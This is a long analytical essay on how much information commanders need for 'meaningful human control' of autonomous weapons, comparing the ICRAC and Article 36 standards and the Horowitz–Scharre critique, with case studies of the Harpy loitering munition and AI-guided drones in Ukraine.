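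ICRAC's wording varied in ways that affect how strict the standard is. In 2014, it called the conditions a minimum and did not specify when the commander must be fully aware. Sharkey's guidelines call for full awareness "at the time of initiating a specific attack". In his speech the following day, he asked for it in "each and every attack" but introduced the conditions with "ideally". On 26 March 2019, Peter Asaro repeated "each and every attack" for ICRAC and offered the conditions as a "good starting point" for discussion.

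The guidelines are inconsistent about whether full awareness is required. They make it part of Level 1, the ideal, and Sharkey allowed that Level 2 could also be acceptable. Yet his conclusion lists it first among the "necessary conditions". He may have meant that an operator at Level 2 must also be fully aware, and that the software only saves the operator the work of finding targets. But he did not mention awareness of the area when he described Level 2, and his use of "ideally" the next day suggests that he might have settled for less.

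Read alone, the phrase "at the time of initiating" would allow the officer to study the whole road at noon, launch the aircraft and learn nothing more before it strikes at two. Sharkey is very unlikely to have intended this, since he also required a means of aborting the attack and an ability to react to changes "in the legitimacy of the targets". The 2019 wording avoids the problem by requiring awareness for the attack as a whole.

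"Each and every attack" does not define how many strikes one attack may contain. But ICRAC's standard gives some protection against the stretching of attacks that Moyes feared, because it is harder to meet for a larger attack. A commander who treated a week of hunting across a province as one attack would need full awareness of the whole province.

### Complete knowledge or relevant knowledge

ICRAC did not define "full" in any of these statements. It cannot have meant complete knowledge, because it wanted human commanders to go on making targeting decisions. Nobody knows who is in every house in a village, so a commander who needed complete knowledge could never attack.

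A more plausible reading is that the commander must know everything about the area that is relevant to the judgement in ICRAC's second condition, including what the target is, why it needs to be attacked and who else might be hurt. The commander would need to know about a school bus on the road, for example, but not a flock of sheep. Asaro's speech supports this reading, because he said ICRAC wanted operators, commanders and planners to make "clear judgements about the validity of every attack at the time of that attack".

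On this reading the two standards are closer, but they can still lead to different decisions. Suppose the officer has a live picture, but trees hide 200 metres of road beside the village, and the officer does not know how many people are under them. Under Article 36's standard, the officer may estimate the number from what is visible elsewhere, if the estimate is good enough for an informed legal judgement. Under ICRAC's standard, the officer lacks a relevant fact and should wait or keep the aircraft away from that stretch. ICRAC was therefore asking for more than existing law, which requires only what is feasible.

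Article 36 and ICRAC were allies when they made these proposals. Article 36's staff belonged to ICRAC at the time, and both organisations helped to found the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots. ICRAC's academics drew on their understanding of machines and operators to spell out what Article 36's phrase "meaningful human control" required. Neither organisation had presented its wording as a rebuttal of the other's.

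### The exception for automatic defences

In the same 2014 statement, ICRAC wrote that some weapons that fire automatically "may be acceptable". It named Phalanx, a gun that protects ships against missiles; C-RAM, which shoots down rockets and mortar shells over land bases; and Mantis, a German system with a similar task. ICRAC called them "SARMO" weapons, short for "sense and react to military objects".

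ICRAC gave several reasons for tolerating them. These weapons repeat a small set of programmed actions in predictable and relatively uncluttered surroundings, with a very low risk of harming civilians. They operate from a fixed base, even when mounted on a ship. People watch them constantly and can shut them down quickly. ICRAC wanted states to be cautious about expanding the weapons' role.

This exception is hard to combine with the three minimum conditions. The crew of a Phalanx can meet the third by switching it off, and may know the surrounding sea well enough to meet much of the first. But a missile may arrive within seconds, which leaves the crew no time for the deliberation the second requires about what the target is and whether destroying it is necessary. On Sharkey's scale, a gun that fires unless somebody stops it is at Level 4 at best. He made no exception for defensive weapons.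 His example of what goes wrong at that level was the Patriot, an air-defence system whose crews shot down two allied aircraft in Iraq in 2003 (he gave the year as 2004).

In 2014, ICRAC answered that these weapons are "not fully autonomous". The difficulty remains, because ICRAC had presented the conditions as the minimum for controlling weapons systems in general. In 2019, it also supported the search for principles of human control that apply to all weapons, "regardless of context, planning or process".

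The crew could also treat switching on the gun as the start of the attack, and consider then what is likely to fly towards the ship over the next few hours and whether any airliners or friendly aircraft will be near. This is a reasonable way to use such a weapon, but it is close to Article 36's approach, in which a commander judges in advance what the weapon will do in a place the commander understands. ICRAC justified the exception with facts that all reduce how much the crew needs to know about each target, and so conceded that the necessary knowledge varies with the danger to civilians and the predictability of the surroundings.

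### A model that varies with the situation

In August 2019, two ICRAC members, Amoroso and Tamburrini, developed this concession into a system. Their ICRAC working paper, *What Makes Human Control over Weapon Systems “Meaningful”?*, argued that no single formula suits every weapon and use. They thought a Dutch proposal to exercise control mainly at the planning stage was too permissive, because the situation may change after launch. They also thought uniform rules for every weapon were too restrictive, since these might ban defensive systems whose lawfulness nobody had disputed. This second criticism fits ICRAC's three conditions, although the paper does not name them as an example of such rules.

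In *Filling the Empty Box*, a shorter version of the argument, Amoroso and Tamburrini described meaningful human control as it then stood as "little more than an empty box". They argued that human control must serve three functions: acting as a fail-safe when a weapon malfunctions, making it possible to hold somebody responsible, and ensuring that a moral agent makes the decisions that affect people's lives and property.

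They proposed to secure these functions through "if-then" rules. The "if" part describes the mission, the place and the way the weapon works. The "then" part sets one of five levels of control, which they took from Sharkey with small changes. Levels 1 and 2 would be the default, and states could use a level with less human control only under an internationally agreed exception.

Level 3 could be enough when planners have already chosen a target they know exists, such as a radar station. The operator would only have to confirm that nothing had changed that might make the attack unlawful. Level 3 would also be the minimum for attacks on people or crewed vehicles in places without civilians, such as the high seas or a desert, so that someone can check whether anyone there is wounded or surrendering. Level 4 would be acceptable only for purely defensive weapons such as Phalanx, Mantis and Israel's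 Iron Dome. If a weapon loiters, learns or operates in a swarm, its behaviour is less predictable and the case for Levels 1 and 2 is stronger.

Amoroso and Tamburrini considered Level 5 incompatible with meaningful control, unless limits on space and time are so strict that every targeting decision can reliably be traced to a human. In their example, a commander sends a salvo of missiles against a particular line of tanks. The missiles divide the tanks among themselves, but the commander has chosen all the targets, so the attack is at Level 1. If the commander instead gives the missiles a box on the map to search for tanks, the weapon appears to make the targeting decisions. They called this second case borderline but refused to make an exception for it.

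Under the model, the officer must choose each vehicle, because the aircraft loiters, looks for targets that nobody has identified in advance and may strike near a village. If the road crossed an empty desert, an agreed exception might let the aircraft select a vehicle for the officer to approve. Even then, the officer could not launch the aircraft without a communications link and wait for the result.

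The model resolves the conflict over Phalanx, but in some cases it permits Level 3, which Sharkey had rejected because of automation bias. An operator who expects to find nothing changed at the radar station may confirm the attack without properly checking. Amoroso and Tamburrini relied on training and design to prevent this. They would also require states to tell one another which weapons they want to exempt and why. States would still have to agree on each exception, however, and a government could describe many weapons as defensive.

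Their information requirements are closer to Article 36's language than to ICRAC's. They asked that operators receive "sufficient" information they can understand about how the machine processes its data, so as to have "adequate situation awareness". They also required the machine to explain why it suggests an action or is about to take one. They acknowledged that most deep neural networks could not do this, and concluded that weapons that fail these tests are incompatible with meaningful control. Purely defensive weapons might need a special regime, because they may have to react faster than a human can follow.

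ICRAC did not formally replace its three conditions with this model, but Asaro recommended the paper to CCW delegates that August, calling it a rigorous analysis with useful concepts for a treaty.

### ICRAC's position in 2025 and 2026

ICRAC kept the word "full" when it wrote to the UN Secretary-General in May 2024. It said that those who operate autonomous weapons or decide to deploy them should have full awareness of the target area "at the time of a specific attack". It added a requirement for enough training and understanding of the system and its likely actions, which brings its list closer to Article 36's.

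ICRAC also wrote that these conditions are impossible to meet "for many" autonomous weapons. In 2018 and 2019, it had treated autonomy and meaningful control as incompatible by definition. By 2024, it had endorsed the Red Cross's proposal to prohibit unpredictable weapons and those that target people, and to regulate the rest through limits such as those on targets, area and duration.

In ICRAC's *Statement on Ethical Considerations in Open Informal Meeting at UNGA 1st Committee* (2025), which he delivered on 13 May, Asaro explained what this would allow. Regulated weapons could autonomously attack objects that are military by nature, such as military vehicles and installations, if people can safely supervise the weapons. They could never attack people directly, or civilian objects that the enemy is using for military purposes. The officer's aircraft might therefore be allowed to strike a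 tank under supervision, but not a civilian lorry carrying shells. Sharkey's scale would have ruled out both. ICRAC has not explained whether the supervisor of a permitted weapon needs full awareness of the area, or how this supervision differs from the Level 4 control that Sharkey rejected.

ICRAC has become stricter about decision-support systems. In April 2025, it wrote to the Secretary-General that producing targets faster and in greater numbers makes human judgement impossible or meaningless in practice. It concluded that armed forces must not use AI in targeting where that use is shown to violate international law. Asaro warned in ICRAC's *Statement on Technical Considerations in Open Informal Meeting at UNGA 1st Committee* (2025) about databases that generate lists of targets faster than people can check whether attacking them is lawful. These objections extend ICRAC's second condition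 of 2014, time to deliberate, to software that does not itself fire weapons.

In August 2026, the newest statements on ICRAC's website dated from May 2025. Stop Killer Robots, the campaign ICRAC helped to found, has continued to press for a treaty. In Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026), published on 12 November, the campaign joined Human Rights Watch and Amnesty International in asking the CCW's Review Conference for a one-year mandate to negotiate a new protocol. In 2024, ICRAC had preferred the UN General Assembly as the forum for a treaty because it feared that a CCW protocol would not address its concerns about human rights.

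## Horowitz and Scharre's comparison of the two standards

In March 2015, a month before the second CCW meeting on autonomous weapons, Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre compared the standards of Article 36 and ICRAC in *Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems*. Horowitz was a political scientist at the University of Pennsylvania, and Scharre, a former Army Ranger, had led the team that wrote the Pentagon's 2012 policy on autonomous weapons. Horowitz and Scharre (2015) preferred Article 36's "adequate" information because people have rarely if ever fought with the full awareness that ICRAC wanted.

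Horowitz and Scharre began by asking what meaningful human control adds to existing law. Some writers treat it as a principle for designing and using weapons so that their use can comply with the law of war. Others treat it as an additional requirement, so that a weapon could satisfy every existing rule and still be unlawful. Horowitz and Scharre took no side, and asked only that any definition address three worries: that nobody would be accountable when a weapon fails, that people would no longer be morally responsible for killing, and that armies would field weapons they cannot control. Their own definition fits the first view much better, because it requires only that a person have enough information to judge whether an attack is lawful. Someone who wants human control for the sake of the victims' dignity might expect the commander to know more.

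### The catapult argument

Horowitz and Scharre argued that a definition of control should allow weapons that armies already use without controversy, especially those that reduce civilian deaths, because governments are unlikely to accept a definition that rules them out. It should also identify what is new about autonomy. In their view, ICRAC's first condition did neither, because armies have lacked "perfect, real-time situational awareness" of the places they attack since they first used catapults, if not earlier. They objected in the same way to ICRAC's demand for a means of aborting an attack, because commanders could not redirect or abort a projectile in flight until modern weapons made it possible. They concluded that ICRAC had described "an idealized version of human control divorced from the reality of warfare".

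Whether governments will accept a rule is a political question, and a rule can be right even if they refuse it. The point about novelty is harder to answer. If a medieval catapult, a First World War howitzer and a drone that hunts for tanks all fail the test of full awareness, the test does not help us work out what might be wrong with the drone.

However, the argument makes ICRAC's standard look stricter than it probably was. If "full" awareness means knowing what is relevant to the legal judgement, not having "perfect" knowledge, a catapult crew shooting at an isolated fort might come close to it. The same crew shooting over a town wall would not, because it cannot see who is in the streets. ICRAC also required the ability to react to a change, which the crew would lack in both cases while the stone was in the air, although the flight lasts only seconds. The catapult is therefore still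 a problem for ICRAC's wording on this reading, but a smaller one than Horowitz and Scharre suggested.

### What people know in five kinds of attack

Before they settled on a standard, Horowitz and Scharre looked at how people control weapons now. They mostly described who decides what, but their examples imply that people use weapons with very different amounts of knowledge.

| Attack | What the person using the weapon knows | What other people or machines contribute |
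|---|---|---|
| Soldiers enter a building | What they see in the room, with perhaps a fraction of a second to tell a civilian from a combatant | Commanders set the rules of engagement and authorise the mission |
| A pilot fires a missile at an aircraft beyond visual range | What the sensors report, and how the missile behaves | Sensors and computers supply all the information about the target, and a computer guides the missile |
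| A pilot bombs a pre-planned, fixed target | The assigned target and what the aircraft's sensors show of it | Lawyers, staff and commanders choose and approve the target |
| A pilot supports troops, with a controller on the ground | What the controller reports and the sensors show | The controller may take the main decision to use the weapon |
| A crew supervises a ship's automatic defences | The surroundings, the system's rules of engagement and how it is operating | The system detects and fires at each incoming threat |

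Horowitz and Scharre considered all of these people to be in meaningful control, unlike someone who sits in a room and, whenever a light bulb comes on, presses a button that fires a weapon. Peter Asaro of ICRAC had used this example earlier. The fighter pilot also acts on signals from a machine, but combines them with knowledge of the missile, the possible targets and the overall situation to judge whether firing is lawful and appropriate.

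The contrast is persuasive for the fighter pilot but less so for the ship's crew, who take no action for each target once the system is in automatic mode. For the ship, Horowitz and Scharre located control in the rules of engagement, the decision to switch the system on and the crew's ability to turn it off. The crew's informed decision is therefore about a situation in which the system will deal with whatever arrives. The officer who launches an explosive aircraft over ten kilometres of road makes a similar decision but does not monitor what happens afterwards.

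None of the five weapons travels out of its user's sight to search for a target. Scharre knew of one that did, Israel's Harpy, which searches for enemy radars and destroys them. In a 2014 CNAS blog post, *Autonomy, “Killer Robots,” and Human Control in the Use of Force*, he wrote that autonomous weapons did not generally exist yet and called the Harpy a notable exception. Because the 2015 examples leave it out, they give the officer little help in deciding how old a photograph may be when software will pick the vehicle two hours later.

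### From the cases to a definition

Horowitz and Scharre were inconsistent about Article 36's proposal. After quoting it alongside ICRAC's, they wrote that the standard for information "may be unrealistic in these proposals", a criticism that applies to both. After discussing the cases, they called ICRAC's standard arbitrary and Article 36's approach "more appropriate", but did not explain the change.

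Horowitz and Scharre probably accepted Article 36's word "adequate" without the list of four kinds of information that went with it. Article 36 had used the word for only one of the four, the context of the target area. Horowitz and Scharre applied it to information about the target, the weapon and the context together, and considered that information adequate if it was enough for a person to make an informed decision about whether their action is lawful. A fighter pilot with seconds to fire could not work through Article 36's list, but might well know enough to conclude that the aircraft ahead is hostile and that no airliner is near it.

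This information is one of three components of control in their definition. People must also make informed, conscious decisions about using weapons, which excludes the person watching the light bulb. Finally, designers must build and test the weapon, and armies must train its users, so that the users can control it effectively. Horowitz and Scharre relied on this last component, whereas ICRAC had relied on a means of aborting the attack. Horowitz and Scharre thought trained users could have effective control over a weapon they cannot recall, because they understand how it will behave in particular surroundings and where its limits are. Some of what the officer needs to know, such as how often the aircraft mistakes an ambulance for a tank, must therefore come from testing before the war.

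Horowitz and Scharre wrote in one place that people need enough information to "ensure" that their action is lawful, and in another that they need enough to "assess" whether it is. "Assess" is the better word, because no amount of information would let the officer ensure that an ambulance will not turn on to the road. It also fits their own cases better, since a soldier with a fraction of a second to act in a doorway cannot ensure that the action is lawful.

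Horowitz and Scharre did not settle at what level somebody must have this information. A commander who sets rules of engagement, a commander who orders a particular attack and an engineer who programs a weapon all exercise some control. Article 36 had insisted on control over each attack. Horowitz and Scharre asked whether this was necessary but did not answer. The amount of information that counts as adequate depends heavily on the answer. Somebody who only approves rules of engagement needs a general understanding of the war, but may know nothing about the place where a particular attack occurs.

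### Relying on other people's decisions

Under this definition, not everyone involved in an attack needs complete information about it. A pilot may rely on the people who chose a pre-planned target, and soldiers entering a building may rely on the commander who sent them. But Horowitz and Scharre added that relying on others does not mean "blind trust" or giving up one's moral judgement. Each person is responsible for their own part in the attack.

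This describes the work of armed forces better than ICRAC's standard, which put the whole burden on one commander or operator, but it does not explain what people must do to avoid blind trust. A pilot could ask when somebody last verified the target, compare the building below with its description, and break off if children appear in the yard. The duty to cancel an attack under Article 57 covers breaking off, while the other two steps depend on what is feasible. A pilot who did all three could still destroy the wrong building because the planners had misidentified it, as they did with the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999.

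The rule on reliance covers only decisions by other people. Horowitz and Scharre accepted that the fighter pilot gets all his information about a distant target from machines, but did not say how far he may rely on a machine's conclusion, such as a label that marks an aircraft as hostile. A staff officer who applied the label could be held responsible for a mistake, but software cannot. If a human must be responsible for every important decision, then either the pilot or the people who designed, tested and approved the software must be responsible for the label.

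### Whether past practice shows what is acceptable

The argument relies on long and uncontroversial use as evidence that people have enough control. But armies used some weapons for generations before most states banned them. *Killer Robots and the Concept of Meaningful Human Control* (2016), a memorandum by the campaign group Human Rights Watch and the Harvard law clinic IHRC, says that disarmament law already prohibits several weapons that lack human control. The anti-personnel mine is one example, because the soldier who lays it does not know who will step on it.

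The history of air defences is also less reassuring than the 2015 paper suggests. Horowitz and Scharre wrote that automatic defensive systems had existed for decades without raising significant questions about their legality or appropriateness. Yet in a footnote they cited the Patriot accidents of 2003 as a real example of a failure for which possibly no human would be responsible. Scharre later told the careers organisation 80,000 Hours that armed forces had not widely used the automatic modes of such systems in conflicts, so the decades of experience may be more limited than the paper implies.

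Ingvild Bode and Tom Watts drew the opposite lesson from the same weapons. In a study of 28 air defence systems, which Bode (2021) described in *Air defence systems set problematic precedents*, they argue that decades of developing, testing and using automation in these systems have gradually reduced meaningful human control. They also analyse failures such as the shooting down of a Ukrainian airliner in January 2020. If they are right, the 2015 standard rests partly on systems in which people had already lost some of the control they should have.

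The method has a related weakness. Horowitz and Scharre chose cases in which they thought control was meaningful, looked for what these had in common and made that their definition. Anyone who doubts that a crew controls its guns in automatic mode has no reason to accept a definition based on that crew.

Horowitz and Scharre could concede much of this and still reject full awareness. The catapult argument requires only that some old weapons were acceptable even though their users lacked full awareness, such as a howitzer firing at a trench many kilometres from any civilian. States banned the landmine but not the howitzer, and a standard that excludes both cannot explain the difference.

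Horowitz defended existing weapons with a different comparison in a March 2026 interview with the podcaster Jordan Schneider, *Autonomous Weapons 101 + Dario v Hegseth*. He described missiles from the 1980s that home in on a radar with no human supervision after launch, and acknowledged that the radar might be on top of a school or a hospital. He said people tend to think such weapons are far better than the area bombing of the Second World War. They surely are, but this does not show that a pilot who fires one knows enough about the building under the radar.

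Scharre had meanwhile proposed a starting point that does not depend on how armies have fought so far. In *Remarks by Paul Scharre to the United Nations Group of Governmental Experts* (2017), delivered in Geneva, he asked which decisions people should still make in war if they had all the technology they could imagine, and why. He thought the reasons for human control mattered more than the specific term used for it.

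### Whether the definition is circular

Defining adequate information as enough to judge whether an attack is lawful was meant to give "adequate" some content. But the definition is partly circular, because an attack's lawfulness depends partly on whether the attacker made enough effort to find out about the target. The attacker must do everything feasible to verify the target, and courts consider what a reasonably well-informed person would have concluded.

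The circularity is only partial, because the law also requires the officer to judge whether the vehicles on the road are military objectives and whether the expected harm in the village would be excessive. These judgments determine which facts the officer needs, such as how many people live at the northern end and how far the charge throws fragments.

The definition may also go further than the duty to take feasible precautions, because an attacker can make every feasible effort and still lack adequate information. Suppose that the officer's only reconnaissance drone has crashed, cloud covers the road and nobody has a map of civilian traffic. The officer has done everything feasible but still knows almost nothing. Under Horowitz and Scharre's definition, the officer lacks adequate information and should not launch. The rule on doubt leads to much the same result, at least where the doubt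 is serious.

The definition does not set how much a human must know. An officer with a two-hour-old photograph can use the definition to work out what to ask, but not to decide whether the photograph is too old. Scharre seems to have accepted this, since he said in a later lecture at Stanford that neither "meaningful human control" nor the Pentagon's "appropriate human judgment" had a working definition in practice (Stanford News, *In Drell Lecture, speaker calls for ethics and humanity*).

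### A stricter rule for autonomous weapons alone

The catapult is a good counterexample to a standard for all weapons, which is how ICRAC presented its conditions. But states could require full awareness for autonomous weapons only. One reason to treat them differently is that a gunner chooses where to aim a shell, while the officer's aircraft may select a vehicle hours after launch. Users who decide less about the target arguably ought to know more about everything that might become one.

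It is hard to say which weapons such a rule should cover. *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* (2025) points out that the usual definition of an autonomous weapon includes the close-in systems that most navies have used for decades to intercept missiles. Horowitz likewise complained to Schneider that attempts to describe what people do not want from AI in weapons can easily include existing weapons that make civilian casualties less likely.

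Lawmakers can write exceptions, however. ICRAC made one for Phalanx and similar guns, and the Pentagon makes a similar distinction in its directive on autonomous weapons. Horowitz, who worked in the office that revised the directive, explains in *Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2025) that some autonomous weapons need two extra reviews by senior officials, while those that defend ships and bases do not. If officials can distinguish these weapons when deciding who must review them, states could do the same when deciding how much their users must know. This answers the catapult argument well, but it does not show that the stricter rule should require full awareness. States could instead limit how large an area an autonomous weapon may search, and for how long.

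In 2015, Horowitz used the catapult argument to help choose between two accounts of meaningful human control. Ten years later, he gave a version of it as the reason the US government opposes the phrase altogether, writing that "meaningful human control" implies a level of supervision that many existing guided weapons do not meet. The US directive requires "appropriate levels of human judgement", which he explained as an informed human decision before the use of force.

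His examples show how general that decision could become. In one, an operator launches a missile that then uses image-recognition software to look for an enemy aircraft, and nobody can overrule it. In a case he called harder, a commander sends uncrewed aircraft into an active war zone with authority to attack enemy bombers. The aircraft find the bombers and fire, and the commander who approved the mission is accountable. The commander may make this decision before anyone has detected the bombers. Moyes had warned against treating a whole mission as a single decision in this way. Horowitz relies on testing and the weapon's surroundings as safeguards. He thinks autonomy is easier to justify on a "cleaner" battlefield and expects an autonomous tank to need a large degree of human oversight.

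### When nobody has enough information

Suppose planners establish on Monday that a warehouse holds ammunition, and lawyers approve it as a target on Tuesday. On Wednesday, the enemy removes the ammunition and refugees move in. On Thursday, a pilot bombs the warehouse. The planners were right on Monday, the lawyers applied the law correctly to the planners' report, and the pilot hit the assigned building. Each can answer for their own part, but nobody had enough information when the bomb fell to judge whether the attack was lawful.

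One could reply that control belongs to the group. An article from the Montreal AI Ethics Institute on teams of soldiers and machines suggests that several actors may exercise control at different moments, and that control emerges from how they interact. This may fairly describe a good headquarters, but it does not help with the warehouse, where the interaction failed.

Horowitz and Scharre could give a better reply from their own definition, which requires people to have enough information to judge whether their own action is lawful. The pilot's action is to drop a bomb on Thursday. A pilot who does not know that the last check was on Monday arguably lacks that information, and going ahead without asking would be close to blind trust. On this reading, somebody must have an up-to-date summary at the time of the strike, but not all the detail behind it. Moyes required something similar in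 2016, when he wrote that information must come together in somebody's judgement.

Kwik (2022), in *A Practicable Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control*, gave this task to one person, the "Deployer", who ultimately decides to use the weapon. Kwik, a legal researcher at the University of Amsterdam, reviewed what governments, organisations and scholars wrote about meaningful human control between 2013 and 2021, and combined their demands into five linked elements. The first is awareness of the technology, the context and how the two will interact. This informs the second, "weaponeering", which is the choice of whether to use the weapon, and the third, "context control", which includes limits on its targets, area and operating time. Awareness and context control allow the deployer to predict what the weapon will do, which is the fourth element. The fifth is accountability, which is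 fair because the deployer could foresee the result and made the choices that led to it.

If awareness matters because it allows prediction, a deployer who knows less can compensate by restricting the weapon more, as Kwik argues with an example from an earlier writer, Mark Roorda. An officer who does not know who is in the village can confine the aircraft to the southern four kilometres of the road. How much information is adequate therefore depends on what the officer allows the weapon to do. If no restriction makes the outcome predictable enough, the officer should choose a different weapon, which Kwik calls the ultimate form of human control.

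Kwik's framework cannot settle whether awareness should be "full" or "adequate". He looked for what the proposals had in common and gave all sources equal weight, so the demands of ICRAC and Article 36 both count as support for awareness, but not for any particular amount of it. He left it to later work to determine how much intelligence and reconnaissance the law requires.

Kwik failed to find common ground on one point, whether somebody must keep a live link to the weapon and be able to intervene. Some of his sources insist that people must take part in decisions in real time, while others deny that the law requires this. He included the link in his framework but warned that opinions differ. For the officer, the answer determines whether keeping the aircraft away from the village is enough, or whether somebody must also watch the road until the aircraft strikes.

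## Weapons that search an area: knowing the kind of target but not the target

Israel's Harpy, an autonomous weapon that several air forces already own, works without the live link that Kwik's sources disagreed about. It is a loitering munition, a small aircraft carrying a warhead. It waits over an area until its sensor detects a target, then dives into the target. Its users know what kind of object it will attack, but not which one.

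### The Harpy from launch to impact

Israel Aerospace Industries (IAI) makes the Harpy to destroy the radars of enemy air defences. IAI's sales brochure *HARPY* (2025) calls it "fully autonomous" and claims more than 40 years of operational experience. The crew launch it from a canister on land or a ship. They don't need to know where the radar is, and IAI advertises this on its website as a source of "unmatched flexibility". Over the search area, the aircraft's seeker picks up radar signals. If a signal matches the target profile, the aircraft homes in on the source and dives, vertically if necessary.

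The target profile describes radio signals, so the object's shape does not matter. A Chinese weapon that looks almost identical to the Harpy gives an idea of what a profile might contain. According to the weapons database armsnet, which cites the Chinese export company, it searches for signals between 2 and 16 gigahertz from up to 25 kilometres away and can hold up to eight preset radar targets. Many airport, weather and ships' radars also transmit in that band, so the profile must include something more specific than frequency, such as the pulse pattern, to exclude them.

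Published figures for the Harpy's endurance vary. The reference page *IAI Harpy* gives an endurance of two hours, a range of 200 kilometres and a top speed of 185 kilometres per hour. At that speed, the aircraft would reach the limit of its range in about 65 minutes, leaving about 55 minutes to search. armsnet gives an endurance of nine hours, perhaps for a later version. By the end of a nine-hour flight, the crew's information about the area would be at least nine hours old.

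| | What the crew can know at launch | What the seeker detects in flight |
|---|---|---|
| Kind of target | The radar signals in the profile | Whether a signal matches |
| Which radar, and where | A rough location, or nothing | The direction of the source |
| Time of the strike | Only the limits set by the flight time | The moment a matching radar transmits |
| People near the radar | What earlier reconnaissance showed | Nothing |

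The seeker cannot detect people, so anything the attacker knows about them must come from another source. This gap is serious because a radar may stand on top of a school or hospital, as Horowitz acknowledged about similar missiles. IAI advertises that crews can launch without intelligence on the radar's location, but a crew who do so cannot have checked what is beside it. This feature makes proportionality hardest to judge.

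IAI calls the Harpy "fire and forget" and does not list a means of recall among its features. IAI's *MINI HARPY* (2025) describes a smaller weapon whose users can abort an attack and try again. Its seeker combines a radar detector with cameras, so it can also attack targets that transmit nothing. Buyers can choose between full autonomy and keeping a person in the loop. The larger Harop has a satellite link through which an operator can select targets during a flight of up to six hours, according to FlightGlobal's *Israel special*. A link is therefore technically possible, and an army that buys a weapon without one needs a reason, such as the enemy's ability to jam the link.

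The Harpy could meet Article 36's standard if the crew have a map of civilian radars and good reason to think nobody lives near the military ones. Staff can prepare much of that map in peacetime because airport radars stay in place. However, the Harpy cannot meet ICRAC's standard if the crew cannot see or respond to changes in the area after launch.

### What drones in Ukraine select for themselves

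Most of the drones in Ukraine that people call AI drones do less than the Harpy. A person chooses the target and software flies the last part of the attack. NPR's *How AI drones are influencing the course of the Ukraine war* (2026) describes a test its reporters watched near Kyiv. A pilot steered a small drone towards an old car on a dirt road and selected the car on a screen. When a red flash showed that the drone had locked on, the pilot let go of the control stick and the drone flew itself to the car. The drone's maker, The Fourth Law, says the software takes over for the last 500 metres.

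At 100 kilometres per hour, the weapon covers 500 metres in 18 seconds. The pilot's knowledge of the target hardly has time to go out of date, so the weapon raises much the same questions as a guided missile. Jamming may still prevent the pilot from calling off the attack if a child runs towards the car.

This kind of guidance spread quickly. In June 2025, the Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* reported that drones with machine learning still needed an operator for tasks such as identifying a target. *Suddenly, Ukraine's A.I. Drones Are Everywhere* (Axe, 2026) dates the guidance's large-scale use to 2025 on small drones and 2026 on longer-range fixed-wing drones. According to Hindustan Times' *A drone picked its own target, and killed three in Ukraine*, the Ukrainian defence ministry said in September 2026 that successful strikes with AI guidance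 had increased tenfold since the start of the year. In the ministry's tests that month, each drone had to lock on to a moving, lightly armoured vehicle from at least 500 metres away.

Even a highly automated weapon can leave the choice of target to a person. Ukrinform's *New Ukrainian drone system automates 95% of Shahed interceptions* describes a system that shoots down Russian attack drones. The operator watches the incoming drones, selects one and authorises the attack, and the system does nearly everything else.

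The distinction is less clear when software finds the target and a person accepts it. In October 2026, Kuzakov and Martyshchenko of Radio Svoboda quoted a user of such software who was delighted that it could spot a target a kilometre away and put a square around it when "you" might not see it at all. If operators approve a square without being able to make out what is inside, they have selected the target only formally.

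Ukraine's "middle strike" drones, which attack supply lines up to 200 kilometres behind the front, are harder to classify. According to the defence ministry's description in Euromaidan Press' *How Ukraine uses AI to guide long-range drone strikes through electronic warfare* (2026), an operator flies the drone to a designated grid square, where the onboard computer takes over navigation and targeting. It looks for military equipment, puts a tracking marker on what it recognises and guides the drone into a dive. A person still chooses the target if an operator confirms the marked vehicle; otherwise, the drone is an autonomous weapon on the usual definition. The ministry's account does not specify whether an operator does this. Its statement in September that a human decides to use the technology does not resolve the question, because a human also decides to launch a Harpy.

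The ministry says the software distinguishes real equipment from decoys by geometry, surface texture and heat. Russian troops have responded by painting zebra stripes on their vehicles to confuse it. An error rate that engineers measured before the stripes appeared may no longer be correct.

The best-documented case of a drone finding its own target is a Russian attack on the city of Zaporizhzhia on 6 July 2026, which Kramer (2026) reported in *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI* for the New York Times. Operators had programmed the drone to fly to a particular petrol station, where Ukrainian investigators believe the software was meant to choose the exact target, probably propane tanks. The drone hit a wall and exploded, killing a 19-year-old student, Tetiana Bubynets, and two men.

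The investigators found no antennas for contact with an operator. They found small, unencrypted Nvidia computers, from which they could read the terrain images used for navigation and the code for the kinds of targets the drones were trained to recognise. This is good evidence that the drones could find a target without a pilot. But it comes from one side in the war, and, as Meduza's *NYT* (2026) points out, the Times report does not show the wreckage of the drone that killed the three people. The reporters photographed parts from two other drones.

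The operators had sent an explosive drone to a petrol station in a city, and it crashed on the way. The deaths do not seem to have resulted from the software mistaking a person or a house for a propane tank. The operators had confined the search to one small place and knew what kind of object the drone would look for. Local officials say Russia has been choosing civilian objects such as fuel pumps for these tests. If so, the operators could have met a demanding standard of information and still carried out an unlawful attack.

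Less has been reported about Ukrainian weapons that choose their own targets. Mykhailo Fedorov, the former defence minister, said in the interview *Political Turmoil Will Not Derail Killer Robot Program, Ousted Minister Says* that Ukraine had tested such a drone in strikes on occupied Crimea but had not mass-produced it. In New Scientist's *Fully autonomous drones have killed human soldiers for the first time* (2026), a senior figure in the Ukrainian arms industry described a test two years earlier with drones set to destroy anything in a given area. Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) names him as Alexander Kokhanovskyy and says the test used ten drones near the town of Chasiv Yar. The government has not confirmed the test, and officially Ukraine does not field such weapons. If the account is true, the target profile hardly distinguished between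 objects, so limiting the attack to enemy soldiers depended entirely on the commander's knowledge that no one else was in the area.

Outside observers will struggle to settle such cases. As the Hindustan Times explains, a drone that follows a chosen vehicle and one that looks for any vehicle may have the same airframe, camera and computer, and differ only in their software.

### How the risk grows with area and time

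An invented example shows how much the size of a search matters. Suppose a weapon searches farmland for armoured vehicles. Civilian vehicles enter at an average rate of *r* per square kilometre per hour. The search covers *A* square kilometres and lasts *T* hours. Each civilian vehicle has a chance *q* of matching the target profile by mistake.

On average, *rAT* civilian vehicles enter during the search, and the weapon mistakes *rATq* of them for targets. If the vehicles arrive at random and the mistakes are independent, the number of mistakes follows a Poisson distribution, so the chance of none is exp(−*rATq*) and the chance of at least one false engagement is 1 − exp(−*rATq*).

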